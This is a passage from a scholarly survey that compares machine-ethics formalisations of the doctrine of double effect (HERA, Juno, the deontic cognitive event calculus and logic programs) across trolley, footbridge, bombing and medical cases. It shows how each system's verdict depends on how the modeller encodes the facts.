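The false belief scores −1 and Mr Smith's health scores 5. If we switch off the false belief, he is no longer motivated, doesn't exercise and doesn't become healthy. So clause 4 fails, although the scores sum to 4. Lindner and colleagues offer another version for people who think lying is wrong in itself. It puts the −1 on the act of lying, so clause 1 fails instead.

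The closeness problem does not arise in this model because the fact that the modeller has labelled bad is also the fact that gets Mr Smith out of his chair. No harmless neighbouring fact could count as the robot's means instead. In the footbridge case, the collision stops the trolley, but people object to the death. HERA's definitions therefore forbid a robot to deceive Mr Smith for the sake of his health, but permit it to push a man off a footbridge if the modeller has used separate variables for the collision and the death.

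The but-for test has trouble with backup causes, so the ban on lying can fail. Suppose the robot's story gives Mr Smith two false beliefs, one about the junkyard and one about an angry doctor, and either would be enough to motivate him. Switching off one belief leaves the other, so he still exercises, and neither belief is a but-for cause of his health. The sum is 5 − 1 − 1 = 3, so HERA permits the double deception although it forbids the single one. Halpern's definitions allow several facts together to be a cause, so they would count the two beliefs jointly as a cause of his health.

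A modeller could also split the false belief into two variables, one for Mr Smith believing the story and one for his being deceived. He exercises because he believes the story, and he would exercise just as much if it were true. If *believes* scores 0 and *deceived* scores −1, the lie counts as permissible. Few people would accept this excuse from a liar, but it has the same structure as the pusher's.

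Sometimes such a split seems right. The smart home that may not turn on its lights for an evacuation was a real problem in the development of Juno, a reimplementation of HERA. Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher recount in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* that they had meant the house to turn on the lights and evacuate, and had not noticed that the means clause would forbid it. Juno's developers could not agree on a solution. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating resource consumption as a separate consequence of the lights being on.

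This repair would work. If the −1 is assigned to *electricityUsed*, which depends on *lightsOn*, switching *electricityUsed* off leaves the lights on and people can still see their way out. It is also a better description, because the electricity bill doesn't help anyone see. But the equations have the same form as those for *blocks* and *manDies* on the footbridge. A general permission to move negative utilities to downstream variables would cover the man's death too, so anyone who accepts the repair for the house but rejects it for the footbridge needs a reason from outside the equations.

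Juno's version of the means clause matches HERA's clause 4 in words, but the formula printed beside it is stricter. It forbids a bad fact from causing anything that is not itself bad. Read literally, the formula would forbid throwing the switch if a modeller added the workman's funeral to the case with a label of 0.

### What the agent intends

One might expect clause 2 to catch the deaths that clause 4 lets through, since it forbids the agent to intend anything bad. HERA's rules for intention sets are quite permissive, however. A set must be consistent and include the action, and the action must causally influence everything else in it. Nothing requires the set to include the steps by which the agent reaches the goal. Each of the three published sets contains only the act and the end:

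- throwing the switch, and the five not dying;
- throwing the man overboard, and the three not dying;
- lying, and Mr Smith's health.

Lindner and colleagues can therefore say that the robot does not intend the false belief, although its whole plan is to produce one. The robot plainly does intend it in Foot's strict sense, which includes chosen means. Because of the same difference between the two senses of intention, clause 2 does not cover the man's death in the boat and footbridge models.

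Adding the intermediate means would be of limited help. In the footbridge model with two variables, the pusher's means is *blocks*, which scores 0, so the push would still pass clause 2. With one variable, the means is *blocksAndDies*, and the push would fail clause 2 as well as clause 4. For clause 2 to forbid the push in the two-variable model, the modeller would have to list the death as intended, but the closeness problem is about whether the pusher intends it.

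Other models from the same line of work are less uniform. Bentzen's slides list stopping the vehicle among the agent's intentions but not smashing the car, which is just as necessary to the plan. In the smart home example, the lights being on is an intended consequence of switching them on. Since it is labelled −1, it also breaks clause 2, though Dennis and Fisher cite only the means clause.

Writing these sets by hand is also hard for users, as Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues (2021) found in *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* when they built Juno's Kantian component, which needs a list of goals for each action. They had users write one list for the whole system instead, and Juno treats an item on it as a goal of any action that causes it. This saves work and prevents some mistakes, but a means still counts as a goal only if somebody has listed it.

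### Uncertainty between two encodings

HERA can also hold several models at once and give each a probability. Its degree of belief that an action is permissible is the total probability of the models in which it is permissible. Lindner and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that doesn't know whether killing three people is good, or whether baking them a cake is. It starts with four equally likely models, which differ only in what they label good or bad, and revises their probabilities when it sees people praise or punish something. After it sees someone praise a cake, its degree of belief that baking is permissible under double effect rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

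A modeller unsure how to encode the footbridge could put both new models into such a set, each with a probability of 0.5. HERA's belief that the push is permissible would then be 0.5. But the robot could not improve on this figure by the same method, because its updating rule depends only on whether the thing that people praise or punish has a good or bad label. Both models label the fact that includes the man's death −1, so seeing people punish a killing would be equally likely under either, and the probabilities would not change.

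## Removing the victim: the deontic cognitive event calculus

HERA permits the push if the modeller records the collision and the death separately. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also record a person's position and his death as separate facts, but their logic forbids the push because its means test removes the man altogether, not just his death.

The deontic cognitive event calculus builds on an event calculus, a set of axioms about how events start and end fluents (conditions that can change over time). It adds "cognitive" operators for what an agent knows, believes and intends, and a "deontic" operator for what the agent ought to do. Inside knowledge, belief and intention, the calculus blocks the substitution of one term for another that refers to the same thing. Suppose an agent knows that the owner of the knife is the killer but doesn't know that Moe is the killer, and Moe in fact owns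 the knife. If knowledge were an ordinary predicate, one could replace "the owner of the knife" with "Moe" and derive a contradiction. Because the same restriction applies to intention, even a modeller who thinks that the collision and the death are one event could not infer from this identity alone that a pusher who intends the collision intends the death.

### Four clauses and a derived intention

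The modeller writes a set of background formulas, called Γ, which contains the laws of motion, the layout of the tracks and the agent's beliefs and duties. An action satisfies the doctrine if four clauses hold:

- F1: the action is not forbidden.
- F2: the net utility of the fluents that the action starts and ends, added up over every moment to a chosen horizon, is above a threshold.
- F3: the agent intends at least one good effect (F3a) and no bad effect (F3b).
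- F4: no bad effect is a means to a good one.

F3a also requires the intended benefits to outweigh the harm on their own, so an agent can't justify a harm by pointing to a benefit he did not intend. The informal version includes a fifth clause, that the agent would rather not be in the situation, but Govindarajulu and Bringsjord left formalizing it for later.

The trolley cases have two people on the main track, *P1* and *P2*, and a third person, *P3*, whom the agent's action will kill. The utility function assigns −1 to each person's being dead and 0 to everything else, and the threshold is 0.5. No fact has positive utility, so the only possible good effect is the absence of a death. Preventing two deaths and causing one gives 2 − 1 = 1 for each moment, which is above the threshold.

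This calculation depends on a generous reading of F2. Nobody is dead yet when the agent acts, so strictly speaking the action ends no deaths and starts one. F2 and F3a can hold only if the deaths an action prevents count among the fluents it ends. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord simulate each case with and without the action, and comparing the two runs would show which deaths the action prevents.

The agent's intention comes from a duty. Γ includes a formula that obliges the agent to ensure that *P1* and *P2* are never dead. A rule of the calculus turns an obligation into an intention if the agent believes that the obligation exists and that the circumstances in which it applies hold. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord would ideally have the agent derive this duty from more basic premises, but they point out that experimenters also explicitly tell human participants to save the people on the track.

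The derived intention is therefore that *P1* and *P2* never die. It does not refer to *P3*, the trolley or the push, so F3b holds in both cases. The rule only copies the duty the modeller wrote, so the agent's means are missing, as they were from HERA's hand-written lists.

The calculus has rules under which agents know and believe everything that follows from what they know and believe, but it has no published rule of this kind for intention. The pusher can therefore know that *P3* will die without intending the death. This avoids counting every foreseen side effect as intended, but it may count too few consequences as intended. *Hyperintensional Intention* argues that people are rationally committed to intending some, but not all, consequences of what they intend. A logic with no rule for inferring these further intentions cannot even derive that the pusher intends the collision, which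 he plainly does in Foot's strict sense.

### The two simulations

*P1* stands at position 4 on the main track and *P2* at position 5. In the switch case, the trolley can leave the main track at position 3, and *P3* stands at position 3 on the side track. In the footbridge case, the agent pushes *P3* onto position 3 of the main track, where his body damages the trolley and stops it. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord report these figures:

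| | Switch | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas in Γ | 39 | 38 |
| Simulation without the action | 0.591 s | 0.602 s |
| Simulation with the action | 1.116 s | 0.801 s |
| Time to check F4 | 0.49 s | 0.055 s |
| Result of F4 | Holds | Fails |

Their theorem prover took another 0.57 seconds to verify F1 and both parts of F3 for the two cases together. The results for the two cases differ only in F4, the means test. Pushing fails only that test here, whereas Lindner and colleagues also labelled the push itself as bad.

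### How the test removes a person

To test whether *dead(P3)* is a means to saving *P1*, we list the terms in *dead(P3)*. The only term is *P3*, so we delete every formula in Γ that contains it and check whether *P1* still survives.

In the switch case, the deletion removes *P3* from the side track. The agent still diverts the trolley, and *P1* and *P2* still live, so *dead(P3)* is not a means. In the footbridge case, the deletion also removes the formula recording that the agent pushes *P3*, because it contains his name. With nothing at position 3 to stop it, the trolley kills *P1* and *P2*. So *dead(P3)* counts as a means, and F4 fails.

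The test checks whether the rescue depends on the person, not whether it depends on his death. If *P3* stopped the trolley and was only bruised, and the modeller gave *bruised(P3)* a score of −1, the deletion would remove the same formulas and F4 would still forbid the push. The test is close to the check that Thomson proposed and then discarded, and it has the same problem with her loop variant, where F4 forbids turning the trolley because the others would die without the man on the looping track.

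This solves one problem that the planner and HERA could not. A modeller may record the man's position and death in one fact or in two, or add a third for the crushing of his body. Every one of these facts contains his name, so the deletion removes them all, and the push fails however finely the modeller divides the facts. Thomson's handrail case also gets the verdict she wanted, even if the action is *wobble(handrail)* and does not mention him, because wobbling an empty handrail drops nobody onto the track.

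The verdict still depends on how the modeller names objects. Suppose the man's body has its own name, *B*. The agent pushes *B*, the trolley stops when it hits *B*, and, in a separate formula, *P3* dies if the trolley hits *B*. Deleting the formulas that mention *P3* removes only the one about his dying. *B* still stops the trolley, so the push satisfies F4. If the modeller writes *body(P3)* instead of *B*, the push fails again, because that name contains *P3*. It also fails if Γ implies that *B* and *P3* are the same thing, since Govindarajulu and Bringsjord give a variant of the definition for objects with several names. So the pusher's excuse still works under this test if a man and his body are two objects.

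The test's result also depends on how the modeller groups facts into formulas. In the switch case, Γ must record where *P3* is standing and that the switch connects the two tracks. If the modeller joins these facts with "and" into a single formula, Γ still implies the same things. But when the test deletes that formula because it mentions *P3*, it also deletes the connection between the tracks. If a trolley with nowhere to turn keeps to its track, *P1* and *P2* die, so *dead(P3)* becomes a means and the logic forbids throwing the switch. A convention that splits up every "and" beforehand would fix this example, but the published definition doesn't include one.

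### A subtraction in the printed formula

The formula that Govindarajulu and Bringsjord print for the means test does not match their explanation. They write ⊙(*f*) for the terms in a fluent *f*, and ⊗(Γ, ⊙(*f*)) for the formulas in Γ that do *not* contain any of those terms. This second set is already the description of the world without the man. The printed definition then checks what follows from

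Γ − ⊗(Γ, ⊙(*f*))

which subtracts that description from Γ and leaves only the formulas that *do* mention him.

Taken literally, the test of the push would keep the formulas about *P3* and discard those about *P1*, *P2*, the trolley and the laws of motion. The remaining formulas would not imply that *P1* dies, so *dead(P3)* would not count as a means and the push would satisfy F4. In the reported simulation the push fails F4, so the software presumably follows the explanation. Removing "Γ −" from the formula makes it match the explanation.

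F1 seems to contain a similar slip. According to the explanation, the action must not be forbidden, but the printed formula requires that Γ *not* prove that the action is not forbidden. An action that Γ proves to be allowed would therefore fail F1.

### Patients, helpers and the agent's own wrist

Even with the formula corrected, the test classifies many ordinary side effects as means. Suppose a doctor gives Ana an injection that cures an infection and makes her arm sore. The soreness scores −1 and the cure 5, and the doctor intends only the cure. The soreness does nothing to cure her. But the test for whether *sore(Ana)* is a means to *cured(Ana)* deletes every formula about Ana, including the one that records the injection. Without that formula, nobody is cured, so the soreness counts as a means and F4 forbids the injection. The definition requires the harm to come before the benefit, but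 this doesn't exclude the soreness, because a lasting cure still holds at moments after the soreness begins.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord recognised a similar problem. They call their definition "far from perfect" and describe it as a first cut. They give the example of hitting a window with a bat. If one removes both the bat and the window, the window doesn't break, but only because there is no window. They write that when two events have objects in common, "the intuitiveness breaks down", although the definition still gives an answer. That answer happens to be right for the window, since hitting the window does break it. Ana's case has the same structure, but there the definition gives the wrong answer. Medicine normally harms and benefits the same person, so this seriously limits the logic's use in hospitals, where much of the traditional discussion of double effect is set.

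The same mistake can occur when the harm and the benefit fall on different people. Suppose the agent telephones a signalman, who sends the trolley onto an empty siding, saving *P1* and *P2*. As the trolley passes the signal box, it throws up a stone that breaks the signalman's arm. The broken arm scores −1, so the total is 2 − 1 = 1, as in the switch case. Deleting the signalman would leave nobody to divert the trolley, so his broken arm counts as a means and F4 forbids the call. If the stone instead hit a passer-by, the call would be permissible, because deleting the passer-by would leave the rescue intact.

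| Case | If one removes only the harm | If one removes the person |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | The two still live | The two still live |
| Footbridge | The two still live | The two die |
| Injection | Ana is still cured | Nobody is cured |
| Signalman's arm | The two still live | The two die |
| Passer-by's arm | The two still live | The two still live |

Removing only the harm gives the usual answer in every case but the footbridge, where it permits the push. Removing the person correctly forbids the push, but also forbids the injection and the call to the signalman. The test that removes the person fails to connect the harm to what makes the person useful. Quinn's involvement principle, which this test otherwise resembles, at least requires the harm to come from the victim's involvement.

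The agent can also be the person harmed. Every formula that records an action names the agent who performs it, so deleting the agent deletes the action and all its benefits. Suppose the bystander sprains his wrist as he throws the switch, and the sprain scores −0.1. The total is 0.9, still above the threshold. But with the bystander deleted, nobody throws the switch, so his sprain counts as a means to saving *P1* and *P2*. Throwing the switch is therefore forbidden, although it would be permitted if it killed the workman without spraining the bystander's wrist.

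### A different test for planners

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord wanted others to be able to add these clauses to existing systems, and they sketch how this might work for a STRIPS-style planner. STRIPS is a classic format that describes each action by its preconditions, which must hold before the agent can perform it, and the facts it adds and deletes. The sketch includes a new means test that doesn't require removing anyone from the description. An effect *e1* is a means to another effect *e2* if some action in the plan has *e1* as a precondition and comes before the action that adds *e2*.

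Suppose the modeller encodes the push as a single action that puts the man on the track, kills him and saves the two people. The plan has no later step, so nothing in it can be a means to anything else, and the push passes. It still passes if later steps are added, as long as none of them requires the man to be dead. For example, the agent might climb onto the stalled trolley to set its brake and then lead *P1* and *P2* away. Setting the brake requires that something has blocked the trolley, but not that the man is dead. The push fails only if the modeller uses a fused fact such as *deadOnTrack* as the precondition for setting the brake. So the paper's two means tests give different results for the split encoding of its central example, and the STRIPS test reintroduces the dependence on grain that the other test mostly avoids.

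The STRIPS test makes other mistakes too. Suppose an agent drugs a guard so that he can walk past and free two prisoners in a single action. The definition doesn't count the guard's unconsciousness as a means, because it is a precondition of the action that frees the prisoners, not of an earlier one. Or suppose a man running to the switch knocks over a pedestrian, bandages her wound and then throws the switch. The wound is a precondition of bandaging, which comes before the rescue, so it counts as a means to saving the people on the track. It would not have counted if he had left her bleeding. The definition doesn't require the step that needs the harm to contribute to the benefit.

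Govindarajulu and Bringsjord present the definition only as one possible approach, in a section they describe as preliminary. For planners that work in uncertain environments, they suggest dividing each state into separate variables so that a program can tell good effects from bad, but they don't supply a test for whether an effect is a means.

### Triple effect

Frances Kamm proposed the doctrine of triple effect in response to cases like Thomson's loop, which many philosophers and experimental participants consider permissible. As Govindarajulu and Bringsjord describe it, the doctrine permits an agent to use a harm as a means as long as he does not explicitly intend it. They write that their version of double effect "subsumes" triple effect through the means condition.

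It does so only in that one can get triple effect by leaving F4 out. The logic forbids the loop because of F4, and the remaining clauses permit it, since the agent intends only that *P1* and *P2* survive. But the two simulated cases differed only in F4, so leaving it out also permits the push. To allow the loop and forbid the push, the logic would need to attribute different intentions to the two agents, but its rule for deriving intentions gives both the same one. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord did not simulate the loop, so their results do not show this problem.

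### Self-sacrifice and the missing clause

In *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics*, Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019) set out a later version of the doctrine that allows for self-sacrifice. They think the standard doctrine cannot account for people who give up their own lives to save others. The new means condition still prohibits using bad effects as a means, "unless *a* knows that the bad effects are confined to only *a* itself", where *a* is the agent. The first two conditions now require the agent to *believe* that the action is not forbidden and that its net benefit is large enough.

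For the exception to apply, agents must know something about themselves as themselves. A soldier might know that a grenade will hurt only the person nearest to it without realising that he is that person. Logicians call the missing knowledge *de se*. Govindarajulu and colleagues list expressing such knowledge as a requirement, but they sketch a proof algorithm for a fragment of the calculus that does not include it.

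The exception does not change the definition of a means. The soldier who throws himself on a grenade still counts as using his own death, much as Kagan argued, but the doctrine permits this because the death is his own. This is reasonable for the soldier and for others who harm only themselves while helping people. But the exception may not cover the bystander with the sprained wrist. If "the bad effects" include both the sprain and the workman's death, they are not confined to him, so the exception does not apply. Because the sprain is still a means, he may not throw the switch. The exception would cover him if the phrase referred only to harms used as means.

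Meanwhile, *Counterfactual Conditionals in Quantified Modal Logic* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2018) had supplied the missing fifth clause. First, the agent wants to be in a different situation, where a permitted action that does no harm is available. Second, he believes that in such a situation he would not perform the action he is now considering. Their prover took about 0.8 seconds to derive the first part and 8.4 seconds to derive the second. They repeated the means condition word for word and did not use their new treatment of counterfactuals to revise it.

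A counterfactual test would have been natural, since "would the two have died if *P3* had not?" is a counterfactual question, but Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's definition of counterfactuals is too permissive to answer it. It allows one to prove "if φ were true, ψ would be true" whenever *some* selection of formulas from Γ is consistent with φ and, together with φ, implies ψ. In the switch case, let φ be that *P3* does not die. If we leave out the formula recording that the agent throws the switch, the trolley stays on the main track and kills *P1*, because the calculus assumes by default that nothing happens without an event. If we instead keep that formula and leave out *P3*'s position on the side track, *P1* lives. So the definition supports both "if *P3* had not died, *P1* would have died" and "if *P3* had not died, *P1* would have lived". A means test that relied on the first would forbid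 the bystander to throw the switch. To prevent this, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord would have to specify which formulas must be kept when we suppose that *P3* does not die.

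## Tracing events and querying counterfactuals in logic programs

A logic program is a list of rules, each stating that something holds if certain other things hold. These rules can represent the steps of a causal chain, so a program can compute what follows from an agent's choice. An early set of programs for double effect also contained rules about which killings were intentional. Later researchers tried instead to derive intention from the causal chain, or to test for it by supposing that part of the harm had not happened.

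### A label for intentional killing

In *Modelling Morality with Prospective Logic*, Pereira and Saptawijaya wrote programs for six trolley cases. Each program generates the available decisions and follows them to their outcomes. If the agent saves the five, the program labels the outcome *iKill* for an intentional killing or *niKill* for an unintentional one. A constraint removes every decision that leads to *iKill*, and a preference rule then picks the remaining decision with the fewest deaths.

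In the switch program, the term comes from this rule, where *N* is the number of people killed:

*end(saveMen, niKill(N)) ← turnSide, kill(N)*

The footbridge program has this rule instead:

*end(saveMen, iKill(N)) ← human(X), stopTrain(X), kill(N)*

Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2015), in *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming*, objected that this builds the answer into the program. The conditions of the footbridge rule don't show that the killing is intentional, and a modeller has to write a new program for every case.

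The objection is fair against the switch rule, which just declares the killing unintentional. It is less fair against the footbridge rule, because Pereira and Saptawijaya use much the same rule in the other cases. They count the killing as intentional if a human being, rather than an object, stops or slows the trolley. For example, they permit an agent to collapse a bridge with a man on it in front of the trolley, because the bridge stops the trolley. This general criterion is closer to Quinn's involvement principle than to a ban on intended death.

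If we change the footbridge program so that the man survives, the number of deaths becomes 0 and the outcome is *iKill(0)*. The constraint ignores the number, so it still rules out the push as an intentional killing, even though nobody dies. The program avoids the closeness problem only because it was written to count stopping a trolley with a person as intentional killing.

### The crash on the footbridge

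Berreby and colleagues wanted an "ethics-free" model of the world, with moral rules in a separate layer on top. Their world model is an event calculus like Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's, with the addition of automatic events, which occur whenever their preconditions hold. One model contains both the switch and the footbridge. The five are on section 4 of the main track, and the agent can push the onlooker onto section 2. The push then runs as follows:

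| Time | Events | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent pushes the onlooker; the trolley runs on from section 0 | He is on section 2; the trolley is on section 1 |
| 1 | The trolley runs on from section 1 | The trolley is on section 2 |
| 2 | *crash* | The onlooker is no longer alive; the trolley is no longer on section 2 |

The planning model uses the combined fact *deadOnTrack*, whereas this model records the onlooker's position, whether he is alive, and the trolley's position as three separate fluents. A single event, *crash*, still changes two of them.

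The moral layer depends on what the agent is responsible for. An event is a consequence of an action if a chain of effects and fulfilled preconditions leads from the action to the event. One event prevents a second if it ends a condition that would have led to the second, the second's remaining preconditions hold, and the second never occurs. An event is undesirable if it ends something on a list of rights, which here contains only being alive.

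Berreby and colleagues merge right intention with the means condition, on the grounds that using an event as a means amounts to intending it. They need four rules for this, because an agent can reach a good result either by causing something good or by preventing something bad. The rule that matters on the footbridge forbids an action if it causes an undesirable event that prevents another undesirable event. The program reaches its verdict in four steps:

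1. The push puts the onlooker where the trolley will hit him, so *crash* is a consequence of the push.
2. *crash* ends his life, so it is undesirable.
3. *crash* takes the trolley off section 2, from which it would have run on to section 4, so it prevents the crash into the five.
4. The crash into the five would have ended their lives, so it is undesirable too.

The push is therefore impermissible. Throwing the switch is permissible because the switch itself takes the trolley off the main track, and the later crash into the workman plays no part in saving the people there.

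No other rule forbids the push, so the verdict depends entirely on *crash*. Berreby and colleagues hold that pushing someone off a bridge is wrong, but that pushing, unlike lying or stealing, is not wrong on its own. In their rules, an action is bad in itself only if it directly ends a right, and the push only changes the onlooker's position.

### Splitting the crash

Steps 2 and 3 rely on different effects of the same event. The crash is undesirable because it kills the onlooker, and it prevents the other crash because it stops the trolley. The rules do not require the same effect to make an event both undesirable and useful.

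An encoding that is not in the paper separates the collision from the death. The event *collision* takes the trolley off the track and makes it true, for one moment, that the onlooker has been hit. This triggers a second automatic event, *death*, which ends his life. Every person and trolley ends up in the same condition as in the published program. But the collision no longer ends a right, so it is not undesirable, and although the death is undesirable, it prevents nothing. The means rule therefore does not apply, and the altered program returns both the push and the switch as permissible, whereas the published one returns only the switch.

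The split also exposes a gap in the proportionality condition. The push starts a condition but ends none, so under the rules the collision, not the push, prevents the deaths of the five. Berreby and colleagues print one proportionality rule and describe three more that combine causing and preventing in the same way. If those rules count only what the action itself prevents, they have no benefit to compare with the harm, and they would not stop an agent from pushing ten people in front of the trolley to save five. The means rule in the published model forbids this anyway, so the gap does not affect the verdict.

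A modeller can also make the opposite mistake in the switch case. Suppose throwing the switch triggers a single automatic event, *divert*, which takes the trolley off the main track and kills the workman. This event is undesirable and prevents the trolley from hitting the five, so throwing the switch is impermissible in this model.

A good reason to reject this encoding is that, in the published run, the trolley leaves the main track at time 0 and kills the workman at time 4, and one event should not cover both. An event calculus therefore gives modellers some guidance that the planner's facts did not. Timing helps less in the footbridge case, where the man may die on impact. If he dies in hospital the next day, the modeller can hardly avoid using two events, and the push becomes permissible. Fitzpatrick's constitution criterion gave the same odd result for a delayed death.

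The best repair is probably to extend the list of rights. Berreby and colleagues mention a right to safety. If being hit by a trolley ends a person's safety, the collision is undesirable even when the death is a separate event. The collision with the man also prevents the collision with the five, so the push is impermissible again, no matter when the man dies. The collision with the workman prevents nothing, so the switch remains permissible.

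| Encoding | Undesirable event that the action causes | Does it prevent harm to the five? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push, one *crash* (published) | Crash | Yes | Impermissible |
| Push, separate collision and death (new) | Death | No | Permissible |
| Push, separate events and a right to safety (new) | Collision and death | The collision does | Impermissible |
| Switch (published) | Crash into the workman | No | Permissible |
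| Switch, diversion and death as one event (new) | Diversion | Yes | Impermissible |

However, this repair also requires the modeller to decide when the workman stops being safe. If he stops being safe as soon as the trolley turns towards him, throwing the switch ends his safety directly and counts as bad in itself. To permit throwing the switch, the modeller has to say that the workman loses his safety only on impact.

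Berreby and colleagues' world model therefore contains no moral vocabulary. This is a real improvement on *iKill*, because a single set of rules handles both cases and gives the right verdict when the facts change. For instance, flipping the switch becomes impermissible if more people are on the side track than on the main track. But the model still depends on moral choices. The modeller treats the impact and the death as one event, so whatever the impact achieves, a killing achieves. The program cannot revise this choice, because the events are supplied as input.

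Large events also cause trouble outside the trolley cases. Suppose Ana's injection clears a fatal infection and makes her arm sore in a single automatic event. If freedom from pain is on the list of rights, the event that prevents her death is undesirable, so the doctor is not permitted to give the injection. A modeller would naturally fix this by making the soreness a separate event, which is the same change that permits the push.

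### Changes to the causal rules

In *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2017), the means rule is simpler. It forbids an action that causes a bad event which in turn causes a good one, and does not mention prevention. The paper does not return to the trolley cases, but its rules, applied to the 2015 model, surprisingly make both pushing and throwing the switch impermissible. When the trolley fails to reach the five, no event happens to them, so under the means rule, the crash has caused nothing good. The proportionality rule likewise counts only events that the action causes. Pushing and throwing the switch each cause one death and no good event, for a total of −1.

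To recover the usual verdicts, a modeller would have to add an event for the rescue, which occurs once the trolley no longer threatens the five. The means rule then forbids the push if *crash* covers both the collision and the death, and permits it if they are separate events.

Berreby and colleagues test these rules on a doctor who can give 100 patients one of three treatments. Treatment Gamma cures 50 and kills 30, but 30 of the cures depend on organs from the patients who die. In the code, the event *kill* directly produces the condition that leads to those 30 cures. A bad event thus causes a good one, so Gamma is impermissible under the rules.

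But the surviving patients need the organs, not the deaths. Suppose instead that the treatment leads to an event *takeOrgans*, which separately leads to 30 deaths and 30 cures, so the killing no longer causes any cure. If *takeOrgans* has no moral value of its own, Gamma satisfies the means rule and its total is 50 − 30 = 20, so it becomes permissible. Few people would think this description excuses the doctor.

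The choice of moral theory changes other results. When the doctor values helpfulness, treatment Alpha is impermissible because it cures 15 patients and kills 20. When he instead respects a right to life, any event that involves people without ending their lives counts as good, so the 65 patients whom Alpha leaves unchanged count in its favour and it becomes permissible. By the same definition, being hit by the trolley counts as a good event if a modeller separates the collision in the footbridge case from the death and records that the collision involves the onlooker.

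Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2018), in *Event-Based and Scenario-Based Causality for Computational Ethics*, focus on causation and don't give a new version of double effect. They add omissions as events and distinguish causing an automatic event from enabling someone's choice. If John tells Pat where Sam is and Pat harms Sam, John has enabled Pat's action, but Pat has caused the harm. They also explain that an event counts as preventing whatever its consequences prevent. The push would then count as saving the five, which would close the gap in proportionality, but the rule as printed covers only what the consequences cause or enable.

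Berreby and colleagues' 2018 model also includes counterfactual tests. One checks whether an outcome would still have happened, whatever anyone did, if the agent had chosen otherwise. The model can therefore represent the man's death in the boat dilemma as both caused by the crew and unavoidable, which is a better description than HERA can give.

These tests do not help with closeness because they apply only to actions and omissions, since responsibility concerns what agents choose. A modeller can use them to find out what would have happened if the agent had not pushed, but not if the collision had occurred without the death. Berreby and colleagues acknowledge that their model handles intention "only implicitly".

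### Choosing the antecedent

Pereira and Saptawijaya later replaced the *iKill* label with a counterfactual test. *Counterfactuals, Logic Programming and Agent Morality* evaluates a sentence of the form "If not E had been true, then not G would have been true", where *E* is a morally wrong effect and *G* is the agent's goal. If the sentence is valid, *E* is a means to *G*, and the action is impermissible.

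The procedure adapts three steps from Judea Pearl. The program first finds the choice that explains what happened. It then makes *E* false by blocking the rules that would produce it, leaving the other rules unchanged. Finally, it checks whether *G* still follows. HERA applies the same but-for test to structural equations instead of rules.

Pereira and Saptawijaya, in *Conterfactual in Critical Morality*, write out the programs for the two bombers in full words. The terror bomber's program is:

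*endWar ← terrorCivilians*

*terrorCivilians ← killCivilians*

*killCivilians ← targetCivilians*

*targetCivilians ← terrorBombing*

In the other program, bombing a military target ends the war and also kills civilians, but no rule leads from the killing to the end of the war. The query for both programs is whether the war would not have ended if civilians had not been killed. The terror bomber's raid is impermissible because the war would have gone on, while the other bomber's is permissible because the war would have ended anyway.

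Bennett's objection applies to the rule *terrorCivilians ← killCivilians*, because his bomber needs the civilians only to seem dead. A modeller who agrees with Bennett could write *terrorCivilians ← seemDead* and *seemDead ← targetCivilians*, and leave *killCivilians* as a separate result of the bombing. The war then ends even if we block the killing, so the same query classifies terror bombing as permissible.

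Pereira and Saptawijaya do not query the plain footbridge case. Their nearest example, Loop-Push, combines it with Thomson's loop. The looping side track is empty, and the agent diverts the trolley and pushes a man in front of it:

*saved ← hit*

*hit ← trolleyOnSide, manOnSide*

*trolleyOnSide ← divert*

*manOnSide ← push*

The query is whether the five would have died if the trolley had not hit the man. They would have, so the action is impermissible. The harm in this query is the man being hit, whereas the harm in the bomber query was killing. The program has no term for the man's death, so it cannot express the same query for this case.

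Adding *dead ← hit* makes it possible to ask that question. The table shows the results for this version of Loop-Push and for the footbridge, ordinary loop and switch cases encoded the same way.

| Case | "Had he not died" | "Had he not been hit" | "Had he not been on the track" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Footbridge | Permissible | Impermissible | Impermissible |
| Loop-Push | Permissible | Impermissible | Impermissible |
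| Loop | Permissible | Impermissible | Impermissible |
| Switch | Permissible | Permissible | Permissible |

All the answers in a row come from the same program, so this difference depends on which fact the query removes, not on how the modeller divides the facts. "Had he not been on the track" amounts to Thomson's check, in which we imagine the victim absent. It does not quite fit the form of the test, because standing on a track is not a morally wrong effect. Being hit by a trolley plausibly is one, so "had he not been hit" is the most defensible choice. It is also close to Quinn's view, since it rules out using the collision but leaves open whether the agent intends the death.

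Pereira and Saptawijaya do not argue for this choice. They write that, to "come up with the impermissibility" of diverting the trolley in the loop case, one has to show that the query about being hit is valid. This comes close to what Delaney called backsolving, because they seem to choose the query to fit the verdict. They also say that a constraint against intentional killing, like the one in their earlier programs, works only if the modeller describes the case in enough detail, and they think counterfactuals avoid the need for such a subtle description. But in the footbridge case, the modeller has to choose the antecedent just as carefully.

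The program could perhaps find the antecedent on its own. Pereira and Saptawijaya, in *Agent Morality via Counterfactuals in Logic Programming*, suggest such a search for a different purpose, to discover what an agent could have done to prevent a wrong. If we ran it on the footbridge case to find single changes that would have undone the rescue, it would return the push, the man's presence on the track and the collision, but not his death. Someone would still have to decide whether any of these is the kind of wrong that the doctrine forbids as a means.

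Joint harms require a similar decision. In one of Pereira and Saptawijaya's examples, two allied countries carry out a terror bombing together, and either country's killings would be enough to end the war. If we suppose that one country killed no civilians but the other still did, the war still ends, so the first country's killings do not count as a means. Pereira and Saptawijaya therefore treat the allies as a single agent and suppose that neither killed anyone. The war then does not end, so the killings count as a means and the bombing is impermissible.

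They use a further query for triple effect, which they read as permitting an agent to act *because* a harm will occur but not *in order to* bring it about. The query tests the claim that the trolley would not have hit the man if nobody had pushed him. In the ordinary loop case, nobody pushed him, so the claim is not valid and the agent may divert the trolley. In Loop-Push, the claim is valid, so the action is impermissible. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's logic could not distinguish the two cases in this way.

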